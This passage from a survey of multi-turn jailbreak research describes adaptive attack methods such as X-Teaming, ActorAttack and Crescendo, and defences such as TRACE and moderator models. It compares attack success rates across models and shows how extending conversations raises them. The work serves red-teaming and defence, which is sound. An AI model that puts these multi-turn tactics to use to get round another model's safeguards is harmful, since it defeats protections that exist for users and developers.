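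X-Teaming and Chain of Attack adjust to the target's replies during a conversation, but neither was adapted to X-Guard specifically. MTSA trains attacker and target together, so the target faces attacks that respond to its latest defences.

Training data can also label the turns that prepare an attack. A method by He and colleagues, also called TRACE but unrelated to the defence by Miah and colleagues, finds the earlier turns that a successful attack depends on and trains the target model to respond differently to both those turns and the final one. Leaving the earlier turns out of training made the model more vulnerable to both multi-turn and single-turn attacks. This result supports intervening before the final request, although doing so could also make the model more cautious with harmless questions that resemble the early stages of an attack.

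Another option is to train a separate model to warn the target. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a moderator trained on conversations that people had annotated for hidden malicious intent. The paper reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success with little effect on the target's general abilities. A moderator can protect several models without retraining each one, but it adds another model to run.

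### Resistance of current models

Anthropic and OpenAI each compared the multi-turn results for their 2026 models mainly with those for their own earlier models. These comparisons show whether a company's models are improving, but they don't show how companies rank against each other when they use different attacks and judges.

Wei and colleagues ran the same attacks on models from several developers. With five turns, ActorAttack succeeded on 8.2% of HarmBench requests against GPT-5.6 Luna, 11.3% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 26.4% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 32.7% against the older Llama-3.3-70B. The gap was wider for X-Teaming, which succeeded on 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna and 80.5% against Llama-3.3-70B.

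These rates suggest real progress, but the attacks relied on Qwen2.5-32B, a much older model than most of the targets. Mastermind's results showed how much a stronger planner can matter, so a current attacker model might do considerably better. Feng and colleagues also found low success rates when they ran Crescendo and X-Teaming against GPT-6 Astra, though the same reservation about untrained, older attackers may apply.

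Measured resistance also depends heavily on when the test stops. When Wei and colleagues continued failed ActorAttack conversations for up to five more turns from a shortened history, the attack's success rate tripled to 24.6% against GPT-5.6 Luna and reached 50.3% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Novikova and colleagues recommend that red-team reports state the query budget, backtracking rules and choice of judge, since each can substantially change the result.
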